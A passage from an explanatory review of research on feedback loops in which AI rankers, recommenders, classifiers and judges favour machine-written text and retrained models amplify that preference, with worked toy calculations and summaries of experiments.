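In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out how this preference builds up. They had image generators in mind. Midjourney offers four pictures for each prompt, and the user picks one to enlarge. A public dataset called JourneyDB includes only the enlarged pictures, so a model trained on it learns only from pictures that users picked.

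In the mathematical version, the current model produces K candidates and a person chooses one. Each possible output x has a reward r(x), which expresses how much the person likes it. The probability of choosing x is

e^r(x) ÷ (sum of e^r for all K candidates).

For example, if e^r is 2 for one candidate and 1 for the other, the first wins two-thirds of the time.

The next training set consists of the winners. To find the new share of x, start with its current share, p(x), which is the probability that x fills any one of the K places. Multiply that by the probability that x then beats K − 1 rivals drawn from the same model, and add up the K places. The result is

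new share = p(x) × H(x),

where H(x) is the average of K × e^r(x) ÷ (e^r(x) + sum of e^r for the K − 1 rivals).

H is above 1 for an output that wins more than its fair share of the contests it enters, and below 1 for one that wins less. H rises with the output's reward but can never exceed K. If the next model reproduces its training data exactly, each output's probability is multiplied by its H, and the next round starts from these new probabilities. The model learns the chooser's preference only from how often each kind of output appears in its training data, because it never receives the rewards.

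#### Two styles of writing

The same arithmetic works for text. Suppose a model writes half its texts in a machine style and half in a human style, a selector picks one text from each random pair, and the machine style wins two-thirds of the mixed pairs. A quarter of all pairs contain two machine-style texts and half are mixed, so the machine style's new share is 25% + ⅔ × 50% = 58%. For any share s, the next share is

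s² + 2s(1 − s) × ⅔,

which gives 66% after the second round and 74% after the third.

In a paired-choice test, this selector would have a selection multiplier of 2. In the first round, the odds rise from 1 to only 1.4, because in half the pairs both texts have the same style. With more candidates to choose from, nearly every set includes both styles, and the odds come close to doubling each round. The table shows the share of machine-style text in the training data under four sets of assumptions.

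| Round | Two candidates | Very many candidates | Two candidates, half reference data | Two candidates, earlier data kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 58% | 67% | 54% | 54% |
| 2 | 66% | 80% | 56% | 57% |
| 3 | 74% | 89% | 57% | 59% |
| 8 | 95% | over 99% | 58% | 65% |

In the fourth column, half of each training set is reference data with an even mix of styles. These data pull the share back towards 50% in every round, and the share settles at about 58%, where this pull balances the selector's preference.

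The mix of styles in the reference data matters as much as the amount. If people wrote all the reference data in the human style, the machine style settles at 67% when that data makes up 10% of each training set, and at 25% when it makes up 20%. When the reference data makes up 25% or more, the machine style eventually disappears, because selection multiplies its share by at most 4/3 per round and dilution multiplies it by 3/4 or less. Reference data taken from a web that already contains a lot of machine-written text would do much less to limit the machine style.

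The last column shows what happens if the developer discards nothing and each round adds as much selected text as the original corpus contained. Each addition is then a smaller share of the total than the one before, so the machine style would need roughly 10,000 rounds to reach 95%, compared with eight if each round replaced the data. Keeping old data therefore slows selection but doesn't stop it. The slowdown would be smaller if each round added more text than the last.

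Without a selector, the time one common style takes to eliminate another by chance grows with the size of the dataset, so random loss hardly matters for a corpus of billions of pages. The eight rounds in the example don't depend on the size of the dataset, so a steady preference can change a large corpus in ways that random loss would not.

#### Where the process ends

Ferbach and colleagues prove that if the training data contain only selected output, only the outputs with the highest reward survive. Those outputs keep their original proportions to one another. If a selector rates a thousand phrasings equally highly, all thousand remain, but if it rates one slightly higher, the others eventually disappear. The process also can't create anything the first model couldn't produce.

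The average value of e^r rises in each round by at least

(K − 1) ÷ K × (variance of e^r) ÷ (highest e^r).

In the two-style example, this guarantees a gain of at least 0.0625 in the first round, and the actual gain is 0.083. The gain depends on the variance because choosing between candidates makes more difference when the selector rates them further apart, so the process slows down as variety decreases.

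With very many candidates, repeated selection is mathematically equivalent to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to train chatbots to give answers people like. That method penalizes the model for moving away from the original. Selecting for t rounds gives the same result as setting the penalty's weight to 1/t, so the penalty weakens with each round. Developers who train on selected web text would be doing a kind of preference training based on preferences they didn't choose.

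Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, their model generated 50,000 images, and a simulated chooser kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's estimated probability that an image showed an aeroplane, the output became almost entirely aeroplanes. A second test rewarded the classifier's confidence in whichever class it rated most likely. Some classes grew and others shrank because the classifier is more confident about some kinds of picture, even though the reward was not designed to favour any class. A selector that appears to judge only quality can therefore narrow the range of content.

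When two-thirds of each training set consisted of real images, the ten classes stayed roughly equal. Average confidence still rose before levelling off, so the reference data preserved variety without cancelling the selector's effect. The proof that the model stays close to its reference data applies only when selected output makes up less than 1/K of the training set, which for Midjourney's four pictures would mean less than a quarter.

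### Selection can also prevent collapse

Selection doesn't always harm the model. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a verifier that accepts or rejects each generated example. The verifier can be a person or a better model, so this work is closer to AI selectors than most of the theory is.

The mathematical model uses linear regression, where training means estimating a set of unknown numbers. The verifier has its own imperfect estimate of these numbers and accepts examples that roughly agree with it. This filtering reduces the random error in the next model but introduces the verifier's bias. Over many rounds with growing samples, the model converges to the centre of the verifier's estimate. A stricter verifier makes it converge faster, but to the same point. The model keeps improving if the verifier is right on average, but if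 the verifier is slightly biased, the model improves at first and then stalls or gets worse.

The experiments show the same early gains. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output, keeping the 10% of images of each digit that the verifier rated most realistic. On a scale where lower means closer to real images, the best result was 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on 60,000 real digits. Without a verifier, the images degraded severely. With weaker verifiers, trained on fewer real digits, quality plateaued early or declined. Even the strong verifier limited variety by rejecting too many images of the kinds that were difficult for the generator.

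They also retrained SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, to summarise news articles. In each of 15 rounds, they kept the 12.5% of its summaries that overlapped most with human-written ones. Scores rose and then stabilised, while unfiltered retraining brought no clear gain. The bias described by the theory is a greater concern for search engines and quality classifiers, which have to score text by their own criteria, than for the verifier in this test, which had human-written summaries to compare against.

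Better benchmark scores therefore can't rule out the loop, because a model can improve while it takes on the preferences of the classifier that filters its data. Narrow criteria make the loss of variety worse. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) examines organisations that use their own small datasets to vet synthetic data. These datasets can't represent global diversity, and the paper derives a steady power-law decline in variety.

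### When the preference follows the model

The theory so far keeps the selector's preference fixed, but Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let it change in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. They reason that people who see a lot of model output may come to like it, which then influences what they choose for the next training set.

In their model, each output has a list of features, such as its topic or tone, and a preference is a direction in the space of those features. Outputs that point in the same direction have a higher reward. Each round has two steps. First, selection and retraining change the model as in Ferbach and colleagues' work, with a share η of the training data coming from selected output and the rest from reference data. Then the preference moves towards the new model's average output:

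new preference = (1 − β) × old preference + β × average features of the new output.

β sets the speed of this drift. At 0, preferences never change, and at 1, people want exactly what the model currently produces.

If all training data come from selected output, the system has many possible end points. If a model produces only sports stories and its users want only sports stories, neither will change, and the same is true of any other type. The end point depends on where the system starts. Once a type has a large enough lead in both the model's output and the users' preferences, that lead grows until the type has displaced everything else. Wei and colleagues call this "winner lock-in". It doesn't occur between two types with identical features, because the selector can't tell them apart.

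With enough reference data, the system instead reaches the same end point whatever mix of types it starts with. That end point depends on the reference data, their share of the training set and the details of selection.

#### How much reference data is enough?

The proof requires far more reference data than any developer would use. It applies only when η × (L₁ + 2L₂) is less than 1, where L₁ and L₂ bound how strongly the model changes in response to changes in its own output and in the preference. Both bounds grow very quickly as the selector's choices become sharper. For a selector with almost no preference, selected output must make up less than a sixth of the training data. At the sharpness Wei and colleagues used in their experiments, it must make up less than one part in ten billion. They describe these bounds as worst-case values, and their experiments suggest that much less reference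 data can be enough.

The proof of lock-in is also conservative. For types that share no features, it applies only when one type already makes up more than 87.5% of the output. The experiments are therefore the better guide to what happens when the types start out equally common.

#### Images and news stories

In the main experiment, an image model pretrained on CIFAR-10 generated 10,000 pictures per round, and a simulated user selected 5,000. The ten classes began at around 10% each, but the user initially preferred aeroplanes. After 20 rounds of training on selected pictures alone, more than 95% of the output was aeroplanes. When the user initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. With 90% reference data, the output in both cases stayed close to an even mix. With 50%, aeroplanes levelled off at about half of the output, five times their original share.

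A second image model moved in the same direction more slowly. The share of aeroplanes reached 58% to 59% after ten rounds in three separate runs, while the pictures became blurry. This model learned from its own output less accurately than the theory assumes, and the classifier's confidence fell as the pictures degraded.

For text, Wei and colleagues used GPT-2 and a collection of news stories on world affairs, sport, business, and science and technology. In each round, the model wrote 5,000 texts, and the simulated user kept 2,500. When the user started with a preference for sport, sports stories exceeded 90% of the output by the tenth round. Science and technology stories came to dominate in the same way when the user started with a preference for them. Reference data again limited the shift, but the results were messier than for images. Even when GPT-2 trained only on real news split equally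 among the four topics, it wrote about some topics more often than others, and the shares fluctuated from round to round.

Changing preferences play a smaller part in the experiments than in the theory. β was only 0.01 in the main runs, so the original preference still made up about 82% of the user's preference after 20 rounds. A user whose preference never changed would have produced much the same takeover. Faster preference change can slow the loop at the start, when the model's output is still varied. When Wei and colleagues raised β to 0.3, the preference first moved towards that varied output, which weakened selection and delayed the takeover. Aeroplanes then became common enough to shift the preference back towards them.

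Wei and colleagues also tested whether reference data work better if they over-represent what selection would otherwise eliminate. They wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to keep at least 8% of the output even though selection favoured aeroplanes. When reference data with an even mix of classes made up half of the training data, these four stayed below the target, at 5.9% to 7.7%. Reference data consisting almost entirely of the four classes kept them at 8.4% to 11.3%, even though it made up only a third of the training data.

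### Competing selectors and several models

On the real web, both people and AI systems select text, and they don't always agree. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) analyses an extreme form of disagreement, in which a company pays malicious users to choose bad outputs on a rival's platform so that the rival's next model learns the wrong preferences.

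In their model, malicious users make a fraction φ of the choices and have their own reward. The honest users' average reward still rises if the two groups' rewards are positively correlated, but it may fluctuate or move away from its maximum if they are negatively correlated. Adding real data to the training set doesn't restore the guarantee.

The same mathematics applies if φ is the share of choices that AI systems make. In the two-style example, suppose AI makes 30% of the choices and favours the machine style two to one, while people make the other 70% and have no preference. The machine style then wins 55% of mixed pairs, and its share grows from 50% to 52.5% in the first round instead of to 58%. If people choose the human style in 60% of mixed pairs, the machine style wins only 48% and its share falls. A biased AI selector can therefore fail to increase the machine style's share if people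 with the opposite preference make most of the choices.

Most of the theory also concerns a single model that trains on its own output, but a web crawl contains text from many models. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) study two models that train partly on each other's output. They prove that the pair still settles at a stable point if both use enough real data. But choosing more of one model's training data to match its users' preferences can make that model fit those preferences less well.

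They demonstrated this with two image models, one whose simulated users wanted warm colours and one whose simulated users wanted cool colours. Increasing the selected share of the warm model's training data from 50% to 60% helped when at most 30% of its synthetic images came from the cool model. In a setting with heavier mixing, the same increase made the warm model worse, because many of the added images reflected the taste of the cool model's users. For written text, the effect of mixing would depend on whether AI selectors agree, and source bias suggests that they often do.

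Connections between models also affect ordinary collapse. According to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), a model in a network collapses if data can reach it, directly or through other models, from a model without a stable source. A model trained only on synthetic data can avoid collapse if those data come from a model with stable sources. The share of synthetic text in a corpus is therefore not enough to predict collapse.

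### What carries over to an AI selector

The central calculation works the same way whether a person, a chatbot or a quality classifier does the choosing. H depends only on how often each kind of text wins, which researchers can measure for all three. The calculation can also include a chatbot's order bias, which only slows the process down.

Ferbach and colleagues describe a process that gives people more of what they like. If an AI selector replaces the people, the same proof shows that the model comes to produce what the selector favours. In the product test by Laurito and colleagues, models favoured GPT-4's advertisements while people preferred the human ones, so repeated selection by those models would move the output away from what people want.

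A bigger difference is where the candidates come from. In the models of Ferbach and colleagues and Wei and colleagues, the generator writes every candidate, and reference data enter the training set without passing through the selector. A web corpus's quality classifier, by contrast, scores human and machine-written pages alike. Suppose that, in the two-style example, the selector chooses from a pool in which half the texts come from the current model and half are reference texts with an even mix of styles. The share of machine style in the training data then settles at 66% instead of 58%, because human text stabilises the mix less when it also has to pass the selector.

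The kind of selector determines what text can disappear. A search engine ranks documents that answer the same query, so it can favour one style of writing about sport, but it can't replace every page about business with a page about sport. The takeover by a single topic in the GPT-2 experiment is therefore a poor model of search. A quality classifier compares pages across topics, and FineWeb-Edu's classifier changed the mix of subjects. Quality classifiers also act directly on the corpus, while search engines affect the next training set more slowly and with less certainty.

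The assumption that a model reproduces its training data exactly is also weak, as GPT-2's uneven topics show. After learning from the web, chatbots are trained further on example conversations and human ratings, which can strengthen a style picked up from the web or replace it. A shift in the web corpus therefore need not produce an equal shift in what the finished chatbot writes, and none of these experiments includes both stages.

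The drift in Wei and colleagues' model is the hardest step to apply to AI rankers, because they assume that people get used to what they see. The preference of a ranker with fixed settings changes only when a developer retrains or replaces it. The new preference depends on the new training data, and tests on real rankers have found shifts both towards and away from machine-written text.

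## Checking whether retraining strengthens the selector's preference

A selector with a fixed preference favours machine-written text equally strongly in every round. If developers retrain it on text it has selected, its preference may grow. In the earlier example of a diluted loop, the multiplier stayed at 1.5, half of each new pool came from outside, and the pool share stopped at about 16%. Suppose instead that retraining makes the multiplier equal 1 + 5p, where p is the pool share. The multiplier still starts at 1.5 when p is 10%, but the pool share now climbs to about 34% and the multiplier to 2.7. The formula is invented, and researchers have to test a selector on the same texts before and after retraining to find out whether anything like it happens.

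### Following rankers through training

In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl tested whether further training strengthens a ranker's preference for LLM-generated text. They used four neural rankers: Contriever, E5 and two versions of AugTriever. All four first learn to match related texts without human relevance labels. Developers usually then train such rankers on MS MARCO, a dataset in which people have marked passages as relevant to particular queries. Older rankers such as ANCE skip the first stage, so tests of the trained rankers can't show whether their bias comes from their design or from MS MARCO.

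Xion and Nejdl tested each ranker before supervised training and after separate training runs on MS MARCO, the human-written texts of the test collection, and Llama 2's rewrites of those texts. The table shows Relative Δ at first place. Negative values mean the ranker favoured machine-written copies.

| Ranker and test collection | Before | After MS MARCO | After human text | After machine-written versions |
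|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, SciFact | +19.9 | −25.5 | −16.5 | −57.1 |
| Contriever, NQ320K | +17.7 | −22.6 | +96.4 | −49.7 |
| E5, SciFact | −117.2 | −37.7 | −10.0 | −16.7 |
| E5, NQ320K | +51.0 | −17.2 | +43.7 | −5.7 |
| AugTriever TQGen+, SciFact | −11.3 | −75.9 | +17.1 | −24.5 |
| AugTriever TQGen+, NQ320K | −95.6 | +7.4 | +46.4 | +16.1 |
| AugTriever Hybrid All, SciFact | +8.4 | −71.4 | −10.2 | −54.8 |
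| AugTriever Hybrid All, NQ320K | −91.3 | −5.3 | +32.6 | −3.6 |

Before supervised training, the rankers favoured machine-written copies in four of the eight cases and human originals in the other four. After training on MS MARCO, they favoured the copies in seven. For Contriever on SciFact, the selection multiplier rose from 0.8 to 1.3.

Xion and Nejdl conclude that training on MS MARCO consistently shifts rankings towards machine-written text, but three of the eight results shifted away from it, because those rankers had started with a much stronger preference for it. The AugTriever results are also hard to interpret, because the training made both versions much worse at finding relevant texts. Contriever's reversal is better evidence, because Contriever found relevant texts slightly more often after the training.

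The last two columns matter most for the loop because the training differed only in whether a human or a machine had written the passages. In all eight cases, the ranker trained on machine-written versions was more favourable to machine-written text than the one trained on human text. For Contriever on NQ320K, the multiplier was about 0.35 after human text and 1.7 after machine-written text. However, machine-written training data don't always intensify an existing preference, since E5's strong preference on SciFact shrank from −117.2 to −16.7.

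The experiment compares training on no machine-written passages with training only on machine-written passages. A search company's data would contain a mixture, and the effect could be much smaller if 10% or 30% of the passages were machine-written. Llama 2 wrote both the training rewrites and the test copies, so the rankers may have learned a preference for Llama 2's style rather than for machine-written text in general. The experiment used four rankers, all small by current standards, and only two collections. It did not repeat the retraining with texts the new ranker had selected.

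### The predictability explanation

*Perplexity Trap*, by Wang, Dai and colleagues, offers an explanation of source bias that doesn't depend on machine-written training data. It argues that rankers built on language models give higher scores to text with low perplexity, which favours machine-written copies because they tend to be more predictable. On this account, rankers had the bias before chatbots existed, but it was hard to notice while people wrote nearly everything in the index.

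The first evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who had Llama 2 rewrite the same documents at several temperatures. Temperature controls how random a language model's word choices are. Lower temperatures produced more predictable rewrites, and ANCE gave them higher relevance scores. The correlation between perplexity and score was below −0.8 on all three datasets. However, the analysis compared averages for each temperature, and averages can correlate strongly even when predictability is only weakly related to individual documents' scores.

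The researchers then used a two-stage regression to separate predictability from meaning. The first stage predicts a document's perplexity only from whether a person or a model wrote it, and the second relates the ranker's score to that prediction. The estimated effect was usually weak, and it was negative and statistically significant in 10 of 18 combinations of ranker and dataset.

With only two kinds of author, this calculation reduces to the average score gap between machine and human versions, divided by their average perplexity gap. It isolates the effect of predictability only if the versions differ in no other way that affects the score. If the machine versions also have a clearer structure or more specific words, the calculation counts those advantages as effects of predictability.

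Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for the effect. A gradient describes how a small change to a document's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, would raise or lower a training loss. They prove that, under three conditions,

gradient of the retrieval loss = K × gradient of the language-modelling loss,

where K contains only positive numbers and the multiplication is entry by entry. A small change that makes a document more predictable therefore also raises its relevance score. The conditions are that relevant queries and documents have average embeddings pointing in the same direction, that the layer which predicts words has a particular regular form, and that training for search leaves the rest of the model matched to that layer.

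#### Testing predictability from inside the ranker

Xion and Nejdl objected that earlier work had measured perplexity with a general language model instead of with the ranker. They reattached BERT's word-predicting layer to each trained ranker and used it to calculate how predictable the human-written and machine-written versions of each relevant passage were. They then counted how often the more predictable version also got the higher relevance score. If predictability drove the ranking, this should happen well over half the time.

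Agreement was near or below 50% throughout. On SciFact, it was 42.2% for Contriever and 46.1% for the version trained on MS MARCO, although the MS MARCO version favours machine-written text.

One weakness of the probe is that training for search may have changed the rankers so much that BERT's old layer no longer predicts words properly. The measure of perplexity would then be noisy, which would push agreement towards 50%. But a poor fit would also undermine the theorem, whose third condition is that the layer still fits.

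Wang and colleagues' correction method provides another test. It estimates the effect of perplexity from 128 training examples and subtracts that effect from every relevance score. If perplexity had the same effect in every collection, one correction should remove the bias in all of them. On a collection of COVID-19 research, all six rankers still favoured machine-written text after the correction, though less than before. On a collection of scientific papers, all six switched to favouring human text; RoBERTa, for example, went from −30.9 to +32.1.

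### How human-written data can teach the preference

MS MARCO dates from before chatbots, so its effect on Contriever still needs explaining. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, by Huang, Bi and colleagues, traces the effect to stylistic shortcuts that rankers can learn from relevance labels. The study measured two of these in MS MARCO, where relevant passages, like machine-written ones, were more predictable on average and used slightly more specific words. In the rankers' embeddings, the average shift from irrelevant to relevant passages also pointed partly in the same direction as the shift from human-written to machine-written ones.

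Predictability alone accounted for at most about 0.1% of the variation in relevance scores across about 57.6 million pairs of queries and documents, with correlations between −0.033 and −0.021. But most of that variation comes from what the documents are about, and a small effect can still determine which of two versions of the same text ranks higher.

Huang and colleagues tested their explanation by training three versions of a ranker with the same right answers but different wrong ones. In the first version, every wrong answer was a passage that people had marked as relevant to some other query, so right and wrong answers had a similar style. This ranker's average preference was −0.023 on the study's scale from −1 to 1. The average was −0.097 after adding one wrong answer per query from the wider collection, and −0.109 when all the wrong answers came from there. But the first ranker was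 also worse at finding relevant texts, and changing the wrong answers changes how difficult the training is, so style may not explain the whole difference.

The wider tests support the idea that supervision contributes to the bias. Five rankers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine-written text on all 14 datasets. General-purpose embedding models had mixed preferences, and one of them, BCE, favoured human text on 12 datasets. These models are also built on pretrained language models, so using a pretrained model isn't enough to produce the bias.

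#### What each explanation means for the loop

If Wang and colleagues are right, retraining on human text alone would not remove the preference. They also argue that a ranker with better language modelling will be more accurate and more biased. The preference could then grow as rankers improve, even if no selected text entered their training data. In that case, a stronger preference in a new ranker would not be evidence of a feedback loop.

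If a ranker's preference for machine-written pages comes from its training data, its selections can strengthen that preference in the next ranker. The risk is greatest where a company trains its ranker on clicks. When a searcher clicks a highly ranked machine-written page and never sees the human-written one below it, the company may record the machine-written page as relevant and the human-written one as irrelevant. A developer could interrupt this loop by changing the data, which would be harder if the preference came from the model the ranker is built on.

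The second explanation fits the results better, especially Contriever's opposite preferences after training on human-written and machine-written versions of the same passages. Predictability may still be one of the cues rankers learn from relevance labels.

### Recommenders retrained on simulated clicks

Recommender systems have been tested more fully, over many rounds of retraining. *Exploring the Escalation of Source Bias*, the June 2025 revision of *Source Echo Chamber* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2024), tested four recommenders on product descriptions and purchase histories from Amazon's health, beauty and sports categories. The recommenders processed the descriptions with a small language model, either BERT or RoBERTa, and predicted which product a user would review next. ChatGPT rewrote every description, so each product had a human-written and a machine-written version.

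The study divides the spread of machine-written text into three phases:

1. **Human text dominates.** The recommenders train only on human descriptions but rank both versions. They favoured the machine-written one in 21 of 24 combinations of recommender, language model and product category.
2. **Both kinds coexist.** Machine-written items enter the users' histories, which the recommender reads before making a prediction. Without any retraining, the preference grew as their share of the history rose from 0% to 100%.
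3. **Machine-written text dominates.** Simulated users click on recommended items, and the recommender retrains on those clicks. The share of clicks on machine-written items also sets their share of the histories in the next round.

In the third phase, the recommenders' preference for machine-written text grew from round to round and then levelled off. For the health products, Relative Δ over the top five places, which is negative when machine-written text is favoured, had ranged from about +5 to −37 when the recommenders trained on human text. With the loop running, it reached −109 to −122. The recommender GRU4Rec initially scored machine-written copies 1.2 times as high as the originals, and later scored them about four times as high. Some recommenders for beauty products that initially favoured human text came to favour machine-written text.

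Recommendation accuracy also fell for every recommender in every category, by between 3 and 16 points on a 100-point scale from the first round to the twentieth.

This is the clearest demonstration that retraining can escalate source bias, but the simulation makes escalation easy. In the main runs, users looked only at the top item, so the human-written version had no chance of a click if a recommender put the machine-written version first. Each round's clicks also replaced the previous training targets, with no outside reference data. The bias grew even faster when Zhou and colleagues tried three other models of user behaviour, which they had trained on data. All the clicks were simulated, however. When colleagues of the researchers compared 150 pairs of descriptions, they were about equally inclined to buy from either version, so the simulated preference came from ranking rather than readers'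 taste.

#### Keeping the two versions' scores together

Zhou and colleagues stopped most of the escalation by changing how the recommenders train. A language model first rewrites every item in the training data, whoever wrote the original, so the method needs no AI detector. Training then penalises the recommender whenever an item and its rewrite get different scores:

penalty = |score of the rewrite − score of the original|

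A second penalty does the same for a user's history and a rewritten version of it. It also helps the recommender distinguish between different users' histories. Two adjustable weights balance the penalties against accuracy. Earlier methods pushed recommenders towards human text, so human text came to dominate instead after repeated rounds. Penalising the difference in either direction avoids this.

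When four language models had written the machine versions, the method brought Relative Δ for health products from between −109 and −122 to between −8 and +13. It worked less well when ChatGPT had written them all and Llama 3 supplied the rewrites for training. In that case, two of the four recommenders were still at −26 and −29. Accuracy improved in 8 of 12 cases and fell by less than two points in the others. Most of the reduction in bias came from the penalty on items. Removing it raised GRU4Rec's average bias from 6 to 130, while removing the penalty on histories raised it only to 8.

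### Language models as judges

The results for small rankers may not carry over to the large language models that shortlist applicants or score papers. If such a judge mainly favoured its own prose, replacing it with another company's model would disrupt the loop. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, tested for self-preference in 21,828 choices from the study by Laurito and colleagues, where the same five models both wrote and selected texts. After accounting for how attractive each writer's text was and how much each selector favoured machine text in general, models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than expected. The 95% interval runs from −0.8 to 4.6 points, so the data are compatible with no self-preference. A replacement judge would therefore probably share most of the old judge's preference for machine-written text.

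*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) is the closest test of how training changes a judge. The researchers followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the pretrained model through the further training that turns it into an assistant. At each stage, the model wrote short stories and judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. Because a model that has only been pretrained can't follow instructions, the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to "A" and "B" as the next word instead of asking for a written verdict.

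Training made the stories 7% to 9% more predictable for OLMo-2 and about 24% to 25% for Zephyr, as measured by the other family's pretrained model. The judges' preferences hardly changed. When asked which story was better, no trained judge became even one percentage point more likely to choose the more predictable one. With only ten story prompts, the data can't rule out an increase of about five points for the pairs that differed most. Training did make the judges more sensitive to length and to the order of the stories.

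This is evidence that a model's preferences as a judge don't automatically follow its habits as a writer. But the judge hadn't selected the training texts, and the pairs contained no human-written stories. A judge might also have a preference before this training begins. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found self-preference in both pretrained and further-trained models, and less of it in larger ones.

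In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested repeated retraining on traits other than a selector's preference. They gave language models traits such as superstitious optimism or flattery, then trained each new model on its predecessor's output. When the output was documents, as it would be on the web, the trait usually stayed level or faded, and it grew substantially in only 12 of 270 trials.

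The traits grew much more reliably when training included selection. Each round taught the model to prefer its latest answers to those of the original model, and training continued from the previous round's model. When training restarted from the original model each time, the growth mostly disappeared. If a judge's preference for machine-written text behaves like these traits, a company that continually updates one judge runs a greater risk of strengthening that preference than one that trains each judge afresh. Testing this would require repeatedly retraining a judge on texts it had chosen and giving it the same pairs of human-written and machine-written texts after every round.

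## Judging whether the loop as a whole is running

The loop can fail to sustain itself even if every link is real, because the links may be too weak in combination. A small, simplified model illustrates how strong they have to be together. Its numbers are invented, and it is not a published result.

### A model of the whole loop

Let s be the machine-written share of the pool and m the selection multiplier. By the definition of the multiplier, the machine-written share of what the selector shows is ms ÷ (1 + (m − 1)s). Suppose that a part λ of the next round's text is modelled on what the selector showed and has the same mix of machine and human writing. The rest is independent human writing. Then

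next share = λms ÷ (1 + (m − 1)s).

When s is small, the bottom of this fraction is close to 1, so the share changes by a factor of about λm per round. Machine-written text spreads from a small start only if λm is greater than 1. It stops spreading when the next share equals the current one, which happens when 1 + (m − 1)s = λm, or

s = (λm − 1) ÷ (m − 1).

With λ = 0.8 and m = 2, machine-written text grows from a 10% share to 41% in five rounds and settles at 60%. With λ = 0.8 and m = 1, each round keeps 80% of the previous share, so machine-written text dies out. It also dies out with λ = 0.4 and m = 2, even though the selector favours it two to one.

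The threshold shows how much imitation would be required for the loop to run at a given multiplier. The retriever ANCE had a multiplier of 1.6 in the ranking test, so λ would have to exceed 0.625. In the hiring example where AI drew up 30% of the shortlists, the multiplier was 1.15, and λ would have to exceed 0.87. If the multiplier is below 1, as it was for first place in Google, no value of λ is high enough.

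λ is much harder to measure than m. It combines how much writers copy writing that does well, how much of that text developers train on, and how closely new models reproduce it. The model also keeps m fixed, although real multipliers change with the pool.

*Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (2026) presents a fuller model, in which people and language models both learn from a shared archive and add to it. In its numerical experiments, the system has tipping points. If language models write most of the new text and people rely too heavily on their answers, human skill declines, the archive gets worse, and eventually so do the language models. The researchers fitted the model to Wikipedia before and after ChatGPT and found that the growth of AI content had accelerated.

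### Growth without any preference

Acceleration alone doesn't show that a selector is responsible, because people also publish machine-written text simply because it is cheap. To include this, let a fixed part c of each round's text be machine-written whatever the selector does:

next share = c + λms ÷ (1 + (m − 1)s).

With m = 1, the share settles at c ÷ (1 − λ). The table shows where it settles for several combinations.

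| λ | Multiplier, m | Cheap machine-written text, c | Machine-written share settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 0% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 10% | 18% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 10% | 82% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 16.4% | 82% |

Machine-written text starts at zero and grows to half the pool when the selector has no preference, but only to 18% when the selector penalises it. The last two rows both end at 82%, one because the selector is biased and the other because the supply of machine-written text is larger, so someone who sees only the final share can't tell which caused it.

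How the share reaches that level is slightly more informative. With c at 10% and m = 1, the share rises by 10 points in the first round, then by 8 and 6.4. With m = 2, it rises by 10, 14.5 and 17 points, so growth speeds up at first. The web-wide share measured by Visokay and colleagues has also been growing faster since early 2025. But c may have increased as models became cheaper and better, which would produce the same pattern.

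The diluted loop described at the beginning also works this way. With λ at 0.5 and m at 1.5, it was below the threshold, and the share settled at 16% only because machine-written text kept arriving from outside. Without selection, the share would have stayed at 10%. Selection can therefore raise the share even where it could not sustain growth by itself.

### How a diagnosis can go wrong

An apparent preference may come from differences in quality or reputation. In peer review, most of the extra leniency towards AI-assisted papers disappeared when Sharma and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) found a similar problem in AI search. Pages with FAQ sections, summary boxes or author information received more citations in comparisons across websites, but not in comparisons within the same website, probably because well-run sites add these features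 and also earn citations for other reasons. Pages that matched the questions people ask did receive more citations than others on the same site.

The same check applies to a live audit of Google's AI-written summaries. *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries* (Kakimov, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that the summaries cited AI-generated documents more often than human-written ones, even after accounting for search rank. This is evidence of a citation multiplier above 1 in a system that people use. But the difference came mainly from cited pages that were not among the retrieved results, where accounting for rank is least useful. Comparing pages within the same site would be a stronger test.

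Detectors can also distort the result when they miss text from newer models. *SnapJudge* (2026) tested the commercial detector Pangram 4 on mathematical proofs written by GPT-6 Astra, and the detector labelled only 10.8% of the passages as AI or mixed. The study's own detector caught 27.4% of such passages, and 64.5% after retraining on a small amount of text from the newest models. The problem was smaller in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026), where the newest group of detectors missed 13.4% of texts by the newest models and 6% to 7% of texts by older models.

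A detector that misses the newest machine-written text can make a selector's preference for machine-written text look like a penalty. Suppose a pool contains 60 human-written pages, 20 by an old model and 20 by a new one. A selector shows half of the human-written pages, half of the old model's and all of the new model's, so the true multiplier is 1.5. A detector that recognises only the old model's text finds 20 machine-written pages among the 100 in the pool and 10 among the 60 shown, which gives a multiplier of 0.8.

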